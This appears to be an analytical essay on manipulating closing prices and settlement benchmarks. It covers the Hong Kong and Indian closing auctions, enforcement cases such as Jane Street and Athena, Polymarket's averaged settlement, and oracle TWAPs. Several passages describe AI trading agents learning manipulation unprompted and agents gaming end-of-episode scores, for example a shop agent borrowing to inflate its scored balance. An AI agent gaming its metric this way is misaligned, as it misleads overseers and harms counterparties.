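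The governance website Webb-site objected to this remedy in *HKEx invents square wheel* (2009). Hong Kong had no price limits in ordinary trading, so a limit that applied only in the auction would lock in any manipulation just before it. For example, a trader might push a £100 share to £104 in the last moments of ordinary trading. If the exchange took £104 as its reference price and applied a 3% band, the auction couldn't set a price below £100.88, even if every other trader thought the share was worth £100. Webb-site pointed out that many developed markets used random closing times instead, an option HKEx had left out of its consultation.

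On 5 March 2009, HKEx published *Reminder on Possible Securities Market Volatility And Exchange Participants' Responsibilities*, which gave 22 June as the planned start date for the price limit. Four days later, shares in HSBC, one of the largest companies on the exchange, fell 13.3% in ordinary trading and then, as The Trade reported, another 12.5% in the auction. Much of the second fall came in the last few seconds. Over the day, the bank lost 24.14% of its market value, or HK$127 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *Bank's share dive may prompt early auction curbs*.

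A relatively small amount of trading caused the second fall. HKEx's *Trading in HSBC shares during Today's Closing Auction Session* (2009) reports auction turnover in HSBC of HK$392 million, about a twelfth of the day's trading in the bank's shares. Nearly half of the day's fall occurred in the auction.

On 12 March, HKEx (2009) announced that it would suspend the auction from 23 March. It cited concern about any appearance of abuse and the need to maintain public confidence. The exchange returned to its earlier method, which takes the median of five prices recorded during the last minute of trading.

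The city's markets regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, investigated the HSBC trades and found no manipulation. It decided to reprimand one trader publicly over his orders in the last seconds, but a tribunal upheld his challenge, as Webb-site records. The price fall that led to the auction's suspension may therefore not have been manipulation. When an auction has few orders and leaves no time to react, a large honest sale can move the price just as far as a manipulative one.

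In *Call auction design and closing price manipulation* (2022), Park, Suen and Wan found that prices in Hong Kong reversed more strongly overnight both when derivatives had expired that day and when large orders had arrived just before the close. They conclude that the standard auction was vulnerable to manipulation.

Hong Kong brought the auction back in 2016 with several safeguards that the first version lacked. The new version began with a price limit of 5% either side of a reference price. Traders couldn't cancel orders in the last few minutes, and the auction ended at a random moment within a two-minute window.

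### India moves from an average to an auction

India made the most recent large change. Until August 2026, the closing price of an Indian share was the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of its trades between 3:00 and 3:30 p.m. On 3 August, the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), replaced this average with an auction for every stock that has derivatives. Other stocks still use the average.

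Mehta (2026), in *SEBI's Closing Auction Session*, and the IANS news agency set out the timetable:

| Time (p.m.) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3:00 to 3:15 | Ordinary trading continues, and its VWAP will become the reference price |
| 3:15 to 3:20 | Ordinary trading stops, and the exchange sets the reference price |
| 3:20 to a random moment between 3:28 and 3:30 | Traders enter orders |
| 3:30 to 3:35 | The exchange matches orders and confirms the closing price |

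The National Stock Exchange (NSE), India's largest, set out the rules for its closing auction in *Operational guidelines and Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) on Introduction of Closing Auction* (2026). The closing price must stay within 3% of the reference price, and traders must display the full size of their orders. During the auction, NSE publishes the indicative price and the number of shares that would trade at it. It also publishes the imbalance for all orders at that price and, separately, for market orders alone, so traders can see how much of the imbalance comes from people willing to trade at any price. If the auction produces no price, the reference price becomes the closing price.

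Using the reference price partly resolves Webb-site's objection. Suppose again that a trader pushes a share from £100 to £104 in the last minute of ordinary trading. If volume is the same in every minute, the fifteen-minute average is only about £100.27. The band then runs from about £97.26 to £103.28, so the auction can return the price to £100.

According to Mehta, SEBI wanted to gather orders in one place, make large trades easier, and help funds that track an index. These funds are measured against closing prices, and they can buy at exactly the closing price in an auction but not when that price is an average of thirty minutes of trading. Preventing manipulation wasn't SEBI's main stated aim.

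Mehta also correctly points out that the old average was vulnerable to a single large, well-timed order in a thinly traded stock, but the reform doesn't address this. It moved only stocks with derivatives to the auction. Those tend to trade heavily, while the thinly traded ones remain on the average. For the stocks that moved, the closing price now depends on orders collected over about ten minutes instead of trades over thirty.

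On the auction's first day, the Nifty, an index of fifty large companies, jumped by about 201 points, or 0.8%, between 3:28 and 3:30. Outlook Business' *SEBI examines CAS trades for possible manipulation on first two days* reports that SEBI, the market regulator, asked the exchanges for trading data from those days to check for possible manipulation. On 12 August, its chairman said that it had seen none, according to VCCircle's *SEBI sees no manipulation in stock closing auction, chief says* (2026).

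The next day was the weekly expiry of derivatives on the Sensex, an index of thirty large companies. IANS's *SEBI flags alleged manipulation in first Closing Auction Session order* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, the index jumped during the auction by 362 points in about two seconds, 133 points in twelve seconds and 405 points in 28 seconds. SEBI alleged that two firms, Copthall Mauritius Investment and Mansi Share and Stock Broking, had placed aggressive orders in the companies' shares to move the index and profit from their derivatives. It had made a similar allegation against the trading firm Jane Street in 2025, when the average was still in use.

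The three jumps add up to about 900 points, but the Sensex closed only 250 points, or 0.3%, above its reference level, so most of the movement reversed before the auction ended. That should happen if other traders can see a push and sell into it, though someone may instead have been pushing the other way. Even a 0.3% move could decide whether an option close to its threshold paid out, and the 3% band was far too wide to prevent a move that small.

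The auction was also small on most days. It handled 630 billion rupees on NSE in its first thirty days (Bulusu, 2026, *NSE records ₹630bn turnover during first month of CAS*). On 31 August alone, when funds adjusted their holdings to changes in the MSCI indices, it handled a record 397 billion rupees (Outlook Money, 2026, *MSCI rebalancing drives historic Rs 39,718 crore turnover as closing auction framework*). That was more than three-fifths of the month's turnover, and the other days averaged only about 12 billion rupees each. The index funds that the auction was meant to serve trade heavily in it on a few known dates, while weekly derivatives settle on days when its turnover may be thirty times smaller.

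SEBI hasn't returned to the old average. *SEBI Chief Warns Of Strict Action Against Closing Auction Session Manipulation* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that its chairman argued manipulation is easier to detect in the auction than it was under the average. Investigators do have fewer minutes of trading to examine, and the order book shows how far each order moved the indicative price, but not why the trader placed it. *Sebi lifts ban on JPMorgan unit, Mansi in CAS manipulation charges* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reported on 9 September that SEBI had lifted the interim trading bans on Mansi and on Copthall, a unit of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Lifting the bans doesn't settle whether the firms manipulated the index.

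## How do regulators tell abuse from ordinary trading at the close?

Heavy trading at the close is usually innocent, so a regulator must also show why the trader did it or how it affected the price. The clearest cases rest on what traders wrote and said, because trading records alone often fit more than one explanation. If a program learned the strategy by itself, there may be nobody whose intention explains the trades.

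Index funds often trade at the close, and a bank that has sold options keeps adjusting its hedges until the options expire. Either can move a price in the last few minutes without meaning to, but the order book would look the same as it would for the trader who bought 2,000 shares to push up the price and raise the value of her derivative.

### Intent, recklessness and effect

| Rule | State of mind | Effect on the price |
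|---|---|---|
| US ban on manipulating futures prices | Specific intent to cause an artificial price | An artificial price that the trader caused |
| US rule on the closing period | Intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading | No artificial price needed |
| EU rule on trades at the open or close | No intent needed for a fine | Misleads investors, or is likely to |

The first rule is the hardest to prove. The regulator must show that the price was artificial, meaning it didn't reflect legitimate supply and demand, and that the trader could influence the price, did so and meant to. A trader who tries and fails can still be guilty of attempted manipulation, but the regulator must prove the same intent.

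Congress added the second rule in 2010. It bans conduct in futures and swaps markets that shows "intentional or reckless disregard for the orderly execution of transactions during the closing period". Kluchenek (2013) points out in *Deterring Disruption* that the ban needed no further regulations to take effect. The CFTC (2013) issued guidance on how it would apply the ban. A trader doesn't break the rule through an accident or ordinary carelessness. Her conduct must be intentional, or so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe she didn't know what she was doing. The closing period is the time when the settlement price is being determined, but trading outside it can also break the rule if it disrupts the close.

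Trading firms and exchanges asked the CFTC to require manipulative intent for a violation. They argued that without this requirement, nobody could distinguish the banned conduct from legitimate trading. CME also objected that traders can't assess conditions before every order when the market moves in milliseconds. The CFTC refused because the law Congress passed also covers recklessness.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 treats buying or selling at the open or close as manipulation if the trading misleads, or is likely to mislead, investors who act on the displayed prices. A regulator can therefore fine a trader without proving intent, although EU law requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional cases.

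Regulators who judge trades by their effect don't have to guess at motives, but ordinary trades can have the same effect as manipulation. Suppose an index fund's order lifts a closing price by 1% and the price falls back the next morning. Investors who relied on that close paid too much, just as they would have if a manipulator had placed the order. Whether the fund misled them depends on what they could reasonably expect a closing price to reflect. The regulator must also estimate what the price would have been without the order.

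### Traders who explained themselves

In 2008 the CFTC sued Optiver, a Dutch trading firm, over oil and fuel futures trades in New York. The CFTC alleged that Optiver tried to manipulate prices 19 times in March 2007, succeeded at least five times, and made about $1 million. Optiver used contracts that let traders agree in advance to buy or sell at the day's settlement price.

Suppose a trader agrees to buy 1,000 oil contracts at the settlement price, which is the average price over the last two minutes of trading. She sells 250 contracts at $60.00 a barrel just before those two minutes and the other 750 during them. Her selling pulls the average down to $59.90. She roughly breaks even on the 750, because she sells them at about the price she will pay. She makes ten cents a barrel on the other 250, or $25,000, since each contract covers 1,000 barrels.

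The trades could have been innocent, because anyone who has agreed to buy at the settlement price may want to sell at about the same time to avoid holding oil futures overnight. But the CFTC had emails and recorded calls in which Optiver's staff discussed the scheme and talked of bullying the market. It also alleged that the firm had given the exchange false answers about its trading. Optiver settled in 2012 for $14 million.

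The SEC found in 2014 that Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, had used an algorithm called Gravy to place large orders in the last two seconds of almost every trading day. It did this for about six months in 2009. In the stocks concerned, Athena often accounted for more than 70% of Nasdaq trading in those seconds.

When Nasdaq's closing auction had more buyers than sellers, Athena offered to sell shares in the auction and bought those shares beforehand in ordinary trading. Suppose it had promised 10,000 shares to the auction and bought 9,000 of them at $100.00. If it then bought the last 1,000 at an average of $100.05 and pushed the closing price up to $100.10, it would make $900 on the first 9,000 and $50 on the rest. Filling the imbalance was legitimate and even useful, but the SEC objected to Athena saving some of its buying for the final two seconds to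 move the price.

Staff emails, including a reminder to make the Gravy orders large enough, supported that reading. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, and said its trading had supplied shares when demand was unusually high.

A regulator who looked only for traders who lose money on late trades and make it back on a separate contract would miss both examples.

### A push towards the right price

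The CFTC's case against the trading firm DRW and its founder, Don Wilson, seemed strong. DRW held a large position in a futures contract based on interest-rate swaps, which are agreements to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. According to JD Supra, the CFTC alleged that DRW placed bids during the contract's settlement window over seven months in 2011 to affect the settlement price. A higher price increased the payments DRW received on contracts it already held. In *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, Goelman describes DRW's efforts to move the price as admitted and successful.

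DRW nevertheless won in 2018. As Cleary Gottlieb's *District Court Issues Significant Decision on Market Manipulation Standard* explains, Judge Richard Sullivan accepted that DRW's bids had moved the price in its favour but found no evidence that the resulting price was artificial.

When there were no trades or bids, the exchange based the contract's settlement price on ordinary swaps, which the two parties settled privately. But holders of the exchange's contract paid or received cash every day as its value changed. Suppose someone paying the fixed rate receives $100 when interest rates rise to 4% and pays $100 when they fall to 2%. Over a year, she earns $4 in interest on the money she receives and gives up $2 on the money she pays. If both outcomes are equally likely, she gains $1 on average, an advantage the private swap doesn't give her.

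The contract was therefore worth more than the swap, and the exchange's usual method priced it too low. As the National Law Review reports, the judge held that the two products were not equivalent even when their price, duration and size matched. DRW's bids were genuine offers to buy, which anyone could have accepted. They moved the settlement price towards what the contract was worth, so DRW wasn't gaming the price under the definition of end-of-episode gaming used for agents.

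The CFTC had argued that a price is artificial if someone trades intending to influence it. Proving intent would then automatically prove an artificial price, so the two would no longer be separate requirements. The definition would also cover much honest trading, because anyone who knowingly bids above the market expects to affect the price. Sullivan rejected the argument. Skadden (2018) notes that his decision conflicts with several settlements in which the CFTC had treated intent to affect settlement prices as attempted manipulation, even when the trader also had a legitimate reason to trade.

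The CFTC didn't appeal, according to A&O Shearman. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it applied the law as it stood before the 2010 reforms. Under the newer closing-period rule, the CFTC wouldn't have to prove that a price was artificial, but it would have to show that a trader disregarded orderly trading by making bids nobody accepted.

### Jane Street on expiry days

India's case against Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, relies far more on trading records. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) contains the interim order that SEBI, the Indian regulator, issued on 3 July 2025. The order concerns options on two share indices, mainly Bank Nifty, which covers twelve banks.

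On the days these options expire, trading in them is far larger than trading in the shares. To compare the two, SEBI converts each option position into the index holding that would gain or lose the same amount from a small move in the index. On 17 January 2024, options trading measured this way was 353 times as large as trading in the banks' shares. SEBI argues that a firm with enough money can therefore move the index by trading the shares and profit from its options.

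SEBI alleges that Jane Street engaged in "extended marking the close" on three Bank Nifty expiry days in 2023 and 2024, and on three days in May 2025 with the broader Nifty index. On 10 July 2024, Jane Street sold about 2,800 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million) of bank shares, share futures and index futures between 2:30 and 3:30 p.m. By the close, it held options equivalent to a bet of about 44,154 crore on the index falling. A 0.1% fall would earn that position about 44 crore, while selling 2,800 crore of shares and futures at prices 0.1% worse would cost 2.8 crore.

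It allegedly pushed India's old half-hour average price, which ran from 3:00 to 3:30 p.m. The alleged selling lasted from 2:30 until almost 3:30, much longer than Athena's two seconds.

SEBI alleges a different pattern on fifteen other days, starting in the morning. Its main example is 17 January 2024, when Bank Nifty opened about 1,550 points lower after one of the banks in the index published disappointing results. Jane Street bought bank shares and futures until shortly before noon, while using options to bet on a fall. It then sold the shares and futures, and the index closed near its low for the day. SEBI alleges that the buying misled options traders into accepting bad prices, and that the selling raised the value of Jane Street's options.

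| Crore rupees | 17 January 2024 | 10 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged pattern | Buy in the morning, sell in the afternoon | Sell in the last hour |
| Shares and futures | 4,370 bought, then 5,372 sold | 2,800 sold |
| Bet on a fall through options | 32,115 built up in the morning | 44,154 at the close |
| Gain on options | 735 | 225 |
| Loss on shares and futures | 62 | At most about 1 |

The last figure is an inference. Across all eighteen Bank Nifty days, SEBI puts the losses on shares and futures at 201 crore and the gains on options at 4,474 crore. The fifteen days of the morning pattern account for 199.7 crore of the losses, which leaves about 1 crore for the three days of alleged marking the close. So the losses that SEBI treats as a sign of manipulation are almost absent on the days that most resemble a last-moment push. One possible reason is that SEBI counted losses on trades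 within the day, and a position opened in the last hour and kept overnight might not show a loss until later.

A loss on the shares wouldn't prove abuse, because a hedge loses money whenever the position it protects makes money. SEBI's stronger argument is that on 17 January Jane Street bought a large amount and sold it all within hours, which makes little sense as an investment. The purchases were also only about a seventh the size of the options bet, so they left most of it unhedged.

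### How much did Jane Street move the index?

For each of Jane Street's trades, SEBI subtracted the price of the market's previous trade from the price of Jane Street's, then added up the differences. By this measure, Jane Street pushed Bank Nifty up by 49,048 points on the morning of 17 January, and everyone else pushed it down by 49,194. The index stood at about 46,600, so these figures can't be estimates of how far it would have moved without Jane Street.

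Suppose sellers are asking £100.01 for a share and buyers are offering £99.99. One trader buys at £100.01, someone else sells at £99.99, and this happens a hundred times. By this measure, the first trader has raised the price by £2 and the others have lowered it by £2, but overall it hasn't moved. The measure shows that Jane Street was in a hurry to trade, since it accepted the prices on offer instead of waiting for better ones. That is relevant, but it isn't evidence of a lasting effect on the index.

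For 10 July, SEBI describes a sharp fall in the index during the last 45 to 60 minutes, but its tables show Bank Nifty futures rising from about 52,283 when Jane Street began selling to 52,312 at the end. Its estimates of price impact, 1,109 points down from Jane Street and 1,183 up from everyone else, also add up to a small rise. The index might have risen further without Jane Street's selling, so these figures don't clear the firm, but SEBI then has to show how much further the index would have risen.

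Most of that selling was also in futures, while the settlement price came from trades in the shares themselves. Jane Street sold only 163 crore of shares in that hour. It accounted for 37 to 39% of trading in the banks' share futures. That trading could still affect the settlement price, because other traders tend to bring share prices into line with futures prices, but the effect is less direct.

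SEBI started with Jane Street's thirty most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, narrowed these to expiry days and then looked for suspicious trading. A firm that trades heavily every week will have its best days when the market moves in its favor, whether or not it caused the move. SEBI says that profit isn't evidence of wrongdoing and that its findings rest on the trading patterns. A fairer test of those patterns would also count how often they appeared on days when Jane Street lost money.

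The events of 2025 are harder for Jane Street to explain. In February, the exchange warned the firm about holding large options positions while making trades that could influence the index. SEBI alleges that Jane Street gave assurances, then marked the close in May using only futures. On 15 May, it bought about ₹7,400 crore of futures in the last two hours of trading while holding options that would gain from a rise in the index.

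### Jane Street's defence and the appeal

Jane Street denies manipulation and describes its trades as ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying whichever of two equivalent things is cheaper and selling the other. If the options implied a higher value for Bank Nifty than the bank shares did, an arbitrageur would buy the shares and bet against the index through options. SEBI found this combination on the morning of 17 January. But the two sides of an arbitrage are normally about equal in size, and Jane Street's options bet was more than seven times as large as its share purchases. The excess could have been a separate bet that the index would fall, which is legal unless the firm also pushed the index down.

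Jane Street deposited the 4,843 crore rupees that SEBI called unlawful gains, and SEBI lifted the firm's trading ban later in July 2025. Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, reports that Jane Street's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal on 4 September 2026 that two earlier surveillance reports, one by the exchange and one by a department of SEBI, had found no evidence of manipulation. According to the lawyer, the period they covered largely overlapped with the one in SEBI's order.

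On 5 October, he argued that index stocks had risen while Jane Street was selling, as Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports. The firm hadn't resumed trading in India by then. SEBI replied the next day that it had already supplied more than 10 gigabytes of data and that Jane Street should explain its strategies instead of asking for more documents. SEBI's lawyer said the regulator would probably withdraw the order if the explanation satisfied it, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026). The appeal was then about access to documents, SEBI hadn't finished its investigation, and nobody had yet ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

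### What can a learned strategy intend?

Athena's programmers wrote Gravy, so the code was evidence of what they wanted. But a firm that trains a trading agent may write only the objective, such as making as much money as possible across all its positions. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained found a manipulative strategy without being given a description of how trades affect prices, and a trader in the University of Michigan's simulations learned to move a benchmark because it held a contract whose payout depended on it. In both cases, an investigator could search all the emails and code without finding an instruction to manipulate.

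A rule that requires specific intent gives firms a reason not to examine their agents. If nobody at a firm asked for manipulation or examined what the agent had learned, everyone there can honestly deny intending it. A firm that studies its agent and finds a suspicious trading pattern is in a worse legal position than one that never checks.

Recklessness is a better fit, because it depends on what the firm knew and what risks it ignored. A firm creates an obvious risk of manipulation if it gives an agent a large options position, rewards it for profit and lets it trade the shares while the settlement price is being set. A firm surprised by the result might at first have been merely careless, but that excuse would be much weaker if it kept the agent running after an exchange had warned it about the pattern.

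Regulators can judge trades by their effect on prices without proving intent, but this test could also catch legitimate trading programs. Kansal, in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, argues that SEBI's approach may discourage any algorithm that happens to move prices near settlement, and that firms may have to prove in advance that their strategies don't distort them. He also suggests that regulators could require firms to keep every version of their code and a record of what triggered each strategy.

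For a learned strategy, the saved model would be more useful than the code, because an investigator could rerun it under different conditions, which she can't do with a human trader. She could remove the options position and see whether the agent still sold shares in the last hour, or move the settlement window to the morning and see whether the selling moved too. The results would depend on how realistically the simulator responded to the agent's orders, and an agent that had always traded with an options position might behave oddly without one. But a large change in the selling would show that the position drove the late trades, whatever anyone at the firm had intended.

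Without the saved model, an investigator would have to rely on the trading records, and each kind of evidence in them has an innocent explanation. A large side position gives a firm a motive, but DRW had one too, and so does every bank with options to hedge. Losses that only the side position can justify are stronger evidence, provided they exceed what a hedge would cost. Trading late is weak evidence by itself because index funds also do it, but it is stronger if the firm could have traded earlier at a better price. Prices can also reverse the next morning after a large honest order. SEBI's comparison of 10 July with the following day covers how much Jane Street traded, but not whether the index recovered.

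Two of these signs would be missing for the agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained, because it held no side position and made no sacrifice for one. By contrast, an agent scored on its final state always has something to gain from the final number, so motive can't distinguish an honest agent from a dishonest one. In the shop's case, the £40 fee for borrowing £5,000 over New Year's Eve is better evidence, since the business had no other use for the money.

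## Does averaging over time remove the problem?

Averaging works well against manipulation that fades quickly or costs money to keep up. After one betting market replaced its single closing price with a 60-second average, trading in the last ten seconds stopped overturning results. But a longer average measures the final state less accurately, and it can make a price harder for honest traders to obtain.

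### Polymarket changes its rule

Until August 2026, Polymarket settled its five-minute Bitcoin contract on a single price at the end of the five minutes. On 7 August it switched to an average over the last 30 seconds, and on 14 August it lengthened this to 60 seconds. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before 7 August with the 79 days starting on 14 August.

They first had to decide which contracts somebody had pushed. They divided each contract's five minutes into thirty ten-second intervals and measured the net order flow on Binance in each, $F_1$ to $F_{30}$. Net order flow is the value of Bitcoin bought minus the value sold by traders who accept a price already on offer. They then compared the last interval with a typical earlier one:

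$$\text{push intensity} = \frac{|F_{30}|}{\text{median}(|F_1|, \dots, |F_{25}|)}$$

This ratio is usually about 1. Between February and April 2026, it was above 16 for one contract in ten, and Dai and colleagues treated those contracts as pushed. The final burst averaged $1.7 million in these contracts and $68,000 in the others. The ratio doesn't depend on the betting odds or the result, so selecting contracts this way can't favour those in which a push worked.

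Market makers had far too little at risk to justify buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin as a hedge. A market maker, who stands ready both to buy and to sell, might innocently place a large late order for Bitcoin to cover the risk on contracts sold to bettors. But as the last ten seconds began, market makers had sold only about 1,350 more contracts than they had bought. Each contract pays at most $1, so they stood to lose about $1,400.

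The table shows what happened to late trading under each rule. The last two rows cover contracts in which bettors gave one side at least a 90% chance shortly before the close.

| | Feb–Apr, single price | May–Aug, single price | Aug–Oct, 60-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra order flow in the last ten seconds | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Contracts counted as pushed | 10% | 10.3% | 6.2% |
| Favoured side lost when the push ran against it | 34.2% | 27.1% | 2.5% |
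| Favoured side lost in normal contracts | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The odds come from ten seconds before the close under the single price, but from sixty seconds before under the average, because five-sixths of the average is already determined when ten seconds remain.

The manipulators' profits almost disappeared too. Dai and colleagues labelled a wallet (an account on the blockchain) a manipulator if it had traded in at least five pushed contracts and made at least $2,000 on them in total. In the 79 days before the switch, 921 wallets met this test. Together they made $7.4 million on pushed contracts and lost $1.1 million on the rest. In the 79 days after the switch, the same wallets made about $8,000 on pushed contracts.

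The new rule makes a ten-second push only a sixth as effective, which can end manipulation if a big enough push then costs more than it earns. Between February and April, the wallets labelled as manipulators made about $5,100 on each pushed contract, before subtracting anything they spent on Binance. If buying $1.7 million of Bitcoin and selling it again costs 0.1% of that sum, or $1,700, the push is clearly profitable. To have the same effect under the new rule, the push would have to be six times as large and would cost at least $10,200, about twice what it could earn.

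### Was it the average?

The fall from $7.4 million to $8,000 exaggerates the effect of the new rule, because Dai and colleagues chose the 921 wallets for their profits in the same 79 days that produced the larger figure. Some of the traders were probably just lucky and would have done worse in the next period under any rules. A fairer test would take the 821 wallets that met the same conditions between February and April and follow them through both later periods. Only 323 of the 921 wallets traded after the switch, and a manipulator can open a new wallet that nobody can connect to the old one.

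Publicity may also have driven manipulators away. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their study on 30 June, Bloomberg reported it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced the new rule on 30 July. Manipulators also had less to win, since the amount bet on each contract fell by more than a third between the two periods. The study doesn't separate the three weeks between the Bloomberg report and the switch on 6 August from the weeks before them. If pushes continued at full strength until the switch and then stopped, publicity would be an unlikely explanation.

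However, publicity can explain only why fewer people pushed, not why the remaining late bursts stopped working. About 6% of contracts still had final order flow lopsided enough to count as a push, yet the favoured side lost hardly more often in those contracts than in normal ones. This result is as expected with a 60-second average, and it doesn't depend on which wallets the researchers picked. The average was probably the main cause, though the evidence comes from one change on one website.

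Manipulators could have adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute. To check for this, Dai and colleagues replaced the last ten seconds in their ratio with the last sixty seconds and again selected the top tenth of contracts. In those contracts, a side with at least a 90% chance lost 8.8% of the time when the order flow ran against it, compared with 1.8% in normal contracts. Manipulation could explain this, but news that sets off a minute of honest buying would have the same effect.

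Profits help separate the two explanations, because manipulators should win more when they push. The winners' gains averaged $5,655 in the contracts with the heaviest one-sided trading and $5,574 in the others. The 184 wallets that met the profit test under this wider definition won about as often in normal contracts as in suspicious ones. So there is little sign that manipulators had moved to longer pushes by the end of October.

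It isn't obvious why they didn't, because some of a push made at the start of the minute would probably last to the end. In near-even contracts between February and April, about a quarter of the price move in the last ten seconds reversed in the next ten, and little more reversed in the twenty seconds after that. Those moves include honest trades, so a push from manipulation alone may fade faster. One likely reason they didn't is that a manipulator would have to act before knowing how large a push she needed. She can see how far the price is from the winning side when ten seconds are left, but a minute before the end she has to guess where it will drift, and other traders have time to respond.

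An agent in a predictable environment doesn't face that uncertainty. The shop's agent can calculate exactly how much a loan will add to every later bank balance, so if it were scored on its average balance, only the cost of keeping the loan would discourage it from borrowing. At the rate it paid in December, £40 for three days, borrowing £5,000 all year would cost about £4,900.

### A longer contract without an average

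Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract also settled on a single price until August, but Dai and colleagues found only a small rise in late trading at its close and no detectable effect on prices. To avoid mistaking trading programs that run every fifteen minutes for manipulators, they compared closes that fall on a quarter-hour with those that don't, then subtracted the same difference measured before the contract existed.

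Their model suggests why length helps. Suppose a series of traders each buy or sell one unit, and the contract pays if the price ends above where it started. A final order of one unit can change the result only if the earlier orders are nearly balanced. Two earlier orders cancel out at most half the time. Ten cancel out only if exactly five are buys, which happens at most a quarter of the time, and less often if some traders know which way the price should go.

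One weakness of this evidence is that the fifteen-minute figures come from October 2025 to February 2026, before the five-minute contract opened, so traders may not have learned the trick yet. But the fifteen-minute contract was the most heavily traded of these contracts at the time, so small potential profits can't explain the result.

For agents, a longer episode should help in the same way if the agent only has to reach a pass mark. It won't help if every extra pound raises the score, because a £5,000 loan adds £5,000 to the closing balance whether the episode lasts one year or ten.

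### Price feeds on a blockchain

Averaging over time has a longer history in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain lend money and run markets. A lending program accepts tokens as collateral and needs a price for them. If it reads the price at a single moment, a borrower can push up the price of her tokens, borrow against the inflated value and never repay.

Many of these prices come from a pool that holds tokens and dollars and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. Let the pool hold $y$ dollars. If an attacker buys enough tokens to multiply the price by $r$, and other traders then bring the price back, she loses

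$$y\left(\sqrt{r} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} - 2\right)$$

before fees. In a pool with $10 million, raising the price by 10% for one reading costs about $22,700. Now suppose the lender uses a time-weighted average price (TWAP) over thirty minutes, with a reading every twelve seconds. The attacker must raise 150 readings by 10%. If other traders correct the price after each one, she pays $22,700 every time, or about $3.4 million. Moving the average with one huge push would cost far more, because she would have to multiply the price by 16 for a single reading, at a cost of $22.5 million.

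This fits an earlier finding, cited by Dai and colleagues, that a time-weighted feed raises the cost of manipulation roughly in proportion to the length of its window. But the calculation assumes that other traders keep correcting the price. If nobody else is watching the pool, the attacker can push the price once, wait thirty minutes and sell her tokens back for almost what she paid.

The average also reacts slowly to real changes. If a token loses half its value, a thirty-minute average is still three-quarters of the old price fifteen minutes later. The lender then accepts the token at 50% more than it is worth.

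### The currency benchmark

The world's main currency benchmark, the WM/Reuters 4 p.m. fix, shows the disadvantage of a longer window for users. It sets a daily exchange rate in a market that never closes, and funds with about $6 trillion in assets follow share indices that use it. In June 2013, Bloomberg reported that dealers at large banks had been sharing information about clients' orders to trade ahead of the fix. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion in 2014.

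The Financial Stability Board is an international body that monitors the financial system. Its *Final Report on Foreign Exchange Benchmarks* (2014) traced the concern about malpractice to incentives created by how trading was organised around the fix. The report recommended a longer window, and on 15 February 2015 the window grew from one minute to five.

*Fixing the Fix?* (Evans, O'Neill and colleagues, 2018) studied the change using trading records that identified the firms involved. The fix samples one trade a second from each trading platform and takes the midpoint between the median price of trades made at buyers' quotes and the median price of those made at sellers' quotes, so it isn't strictly an average. A median isn't affected by how extreme an outlying price is, so a few false trades can't move it far.

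To measure resistance to manipulation, Evans and colleagues added five false trades to simulated prices. The false trades moved the five-minute fix about half as far as the one-minute fix, and moved both by less than a basis point (a hundredth of a percent). The simulation assumed that a false trade had no effect on later trades, so it tested only the briefest kind of manipulation. The dealers in the scandal could have a more lasting effect, because heavy buying before and during the window can raise most of the prices in it.

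In the actual market between 2012 and 2014, exchange rates tended to move one way during the fix and back again in the next fifteen minutes. From 2015, this suspicious pattern was gone. Evans and colleagues don't attribute the change to the longer window, because the pattern had been weakening for some time and the banks had by then faced press coverage and fines.

The longer window more clearly made it harder for funds to trade at the fix. A fund that values its holdings at the fix tries to match that rate by trading during the window. A randomly moving price typically moves about $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.2, times as far in five minutes as in one. In simulations, the typical gap between the fund's price and the fix grew by about that factor. In the real market, the gap across all traders rose from 1.2 basis points to 7.1, partly because the difference between buying and selling prices also widened.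 For asset managers, who have the most reason to match the fix, the gap rose less, from about 1.4 to 2.1.

Users have shown little interest in an even longer window. The Full FX's *Want Change at the Fix?* (2022) reports that most respondents told the benchmark's administrator that five minutes was "about right", and that some worried about larger gaps. In *To fix or not to fix, the Fix*, Benenchia, Galati and Lepone (2025) tested windows of ten and twenty minutes on data from 2015 to 2023. They found that longer windows made the fix only slightly more robust, and concluded that the expense and complexity of a change could outweigh the benefit.

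### How long should the average be?

A longer average also measures something different from the final value. Suppose the aim is to estimate a share's value at the close. Its price wanders by about 1p a minute, and a trader pushes it up by 5p for the last ten seconds. If the price follows a random walk with a typical movement of $\sigma$ per minute, its average over the last $T$ minutes typically differs from the true closing value by $\sigma\sqrt{T/3}$, even without the push.

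| Window | Error from the push | Error from real movement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 5.00p | 0 | 5.00p |
| 1 minute | 0.83p | 0.58p | 1.01p |
| 5 minutes | 0.17p | 1.29p | 1.30p |
| 30 minutes | 0.03p | 3.16p | 3.16p |

The first minute of averaging removes most of the error. Beyond that, a longer window soon adds more error by including old prices than it removes by diluting the push. The best window here is about a minute and a half. It would be longer for a bigger push and shorter for a price that moves faster.

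This example holds the push fixed, but a trader would change it when the rule changes. *Robust benchmark design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) includes this response in its model. The benchmark estimates fair market value using data from people whose profits depend on the result. The designer chooses how much weight to give each trade, knowing that the weights affect how people trade. According to Evans and colleagues' summary, the designer has to give up some accuracy to make the benchmark harder to manipulate, and a benchmark based on a thinly traded market is easier to push.

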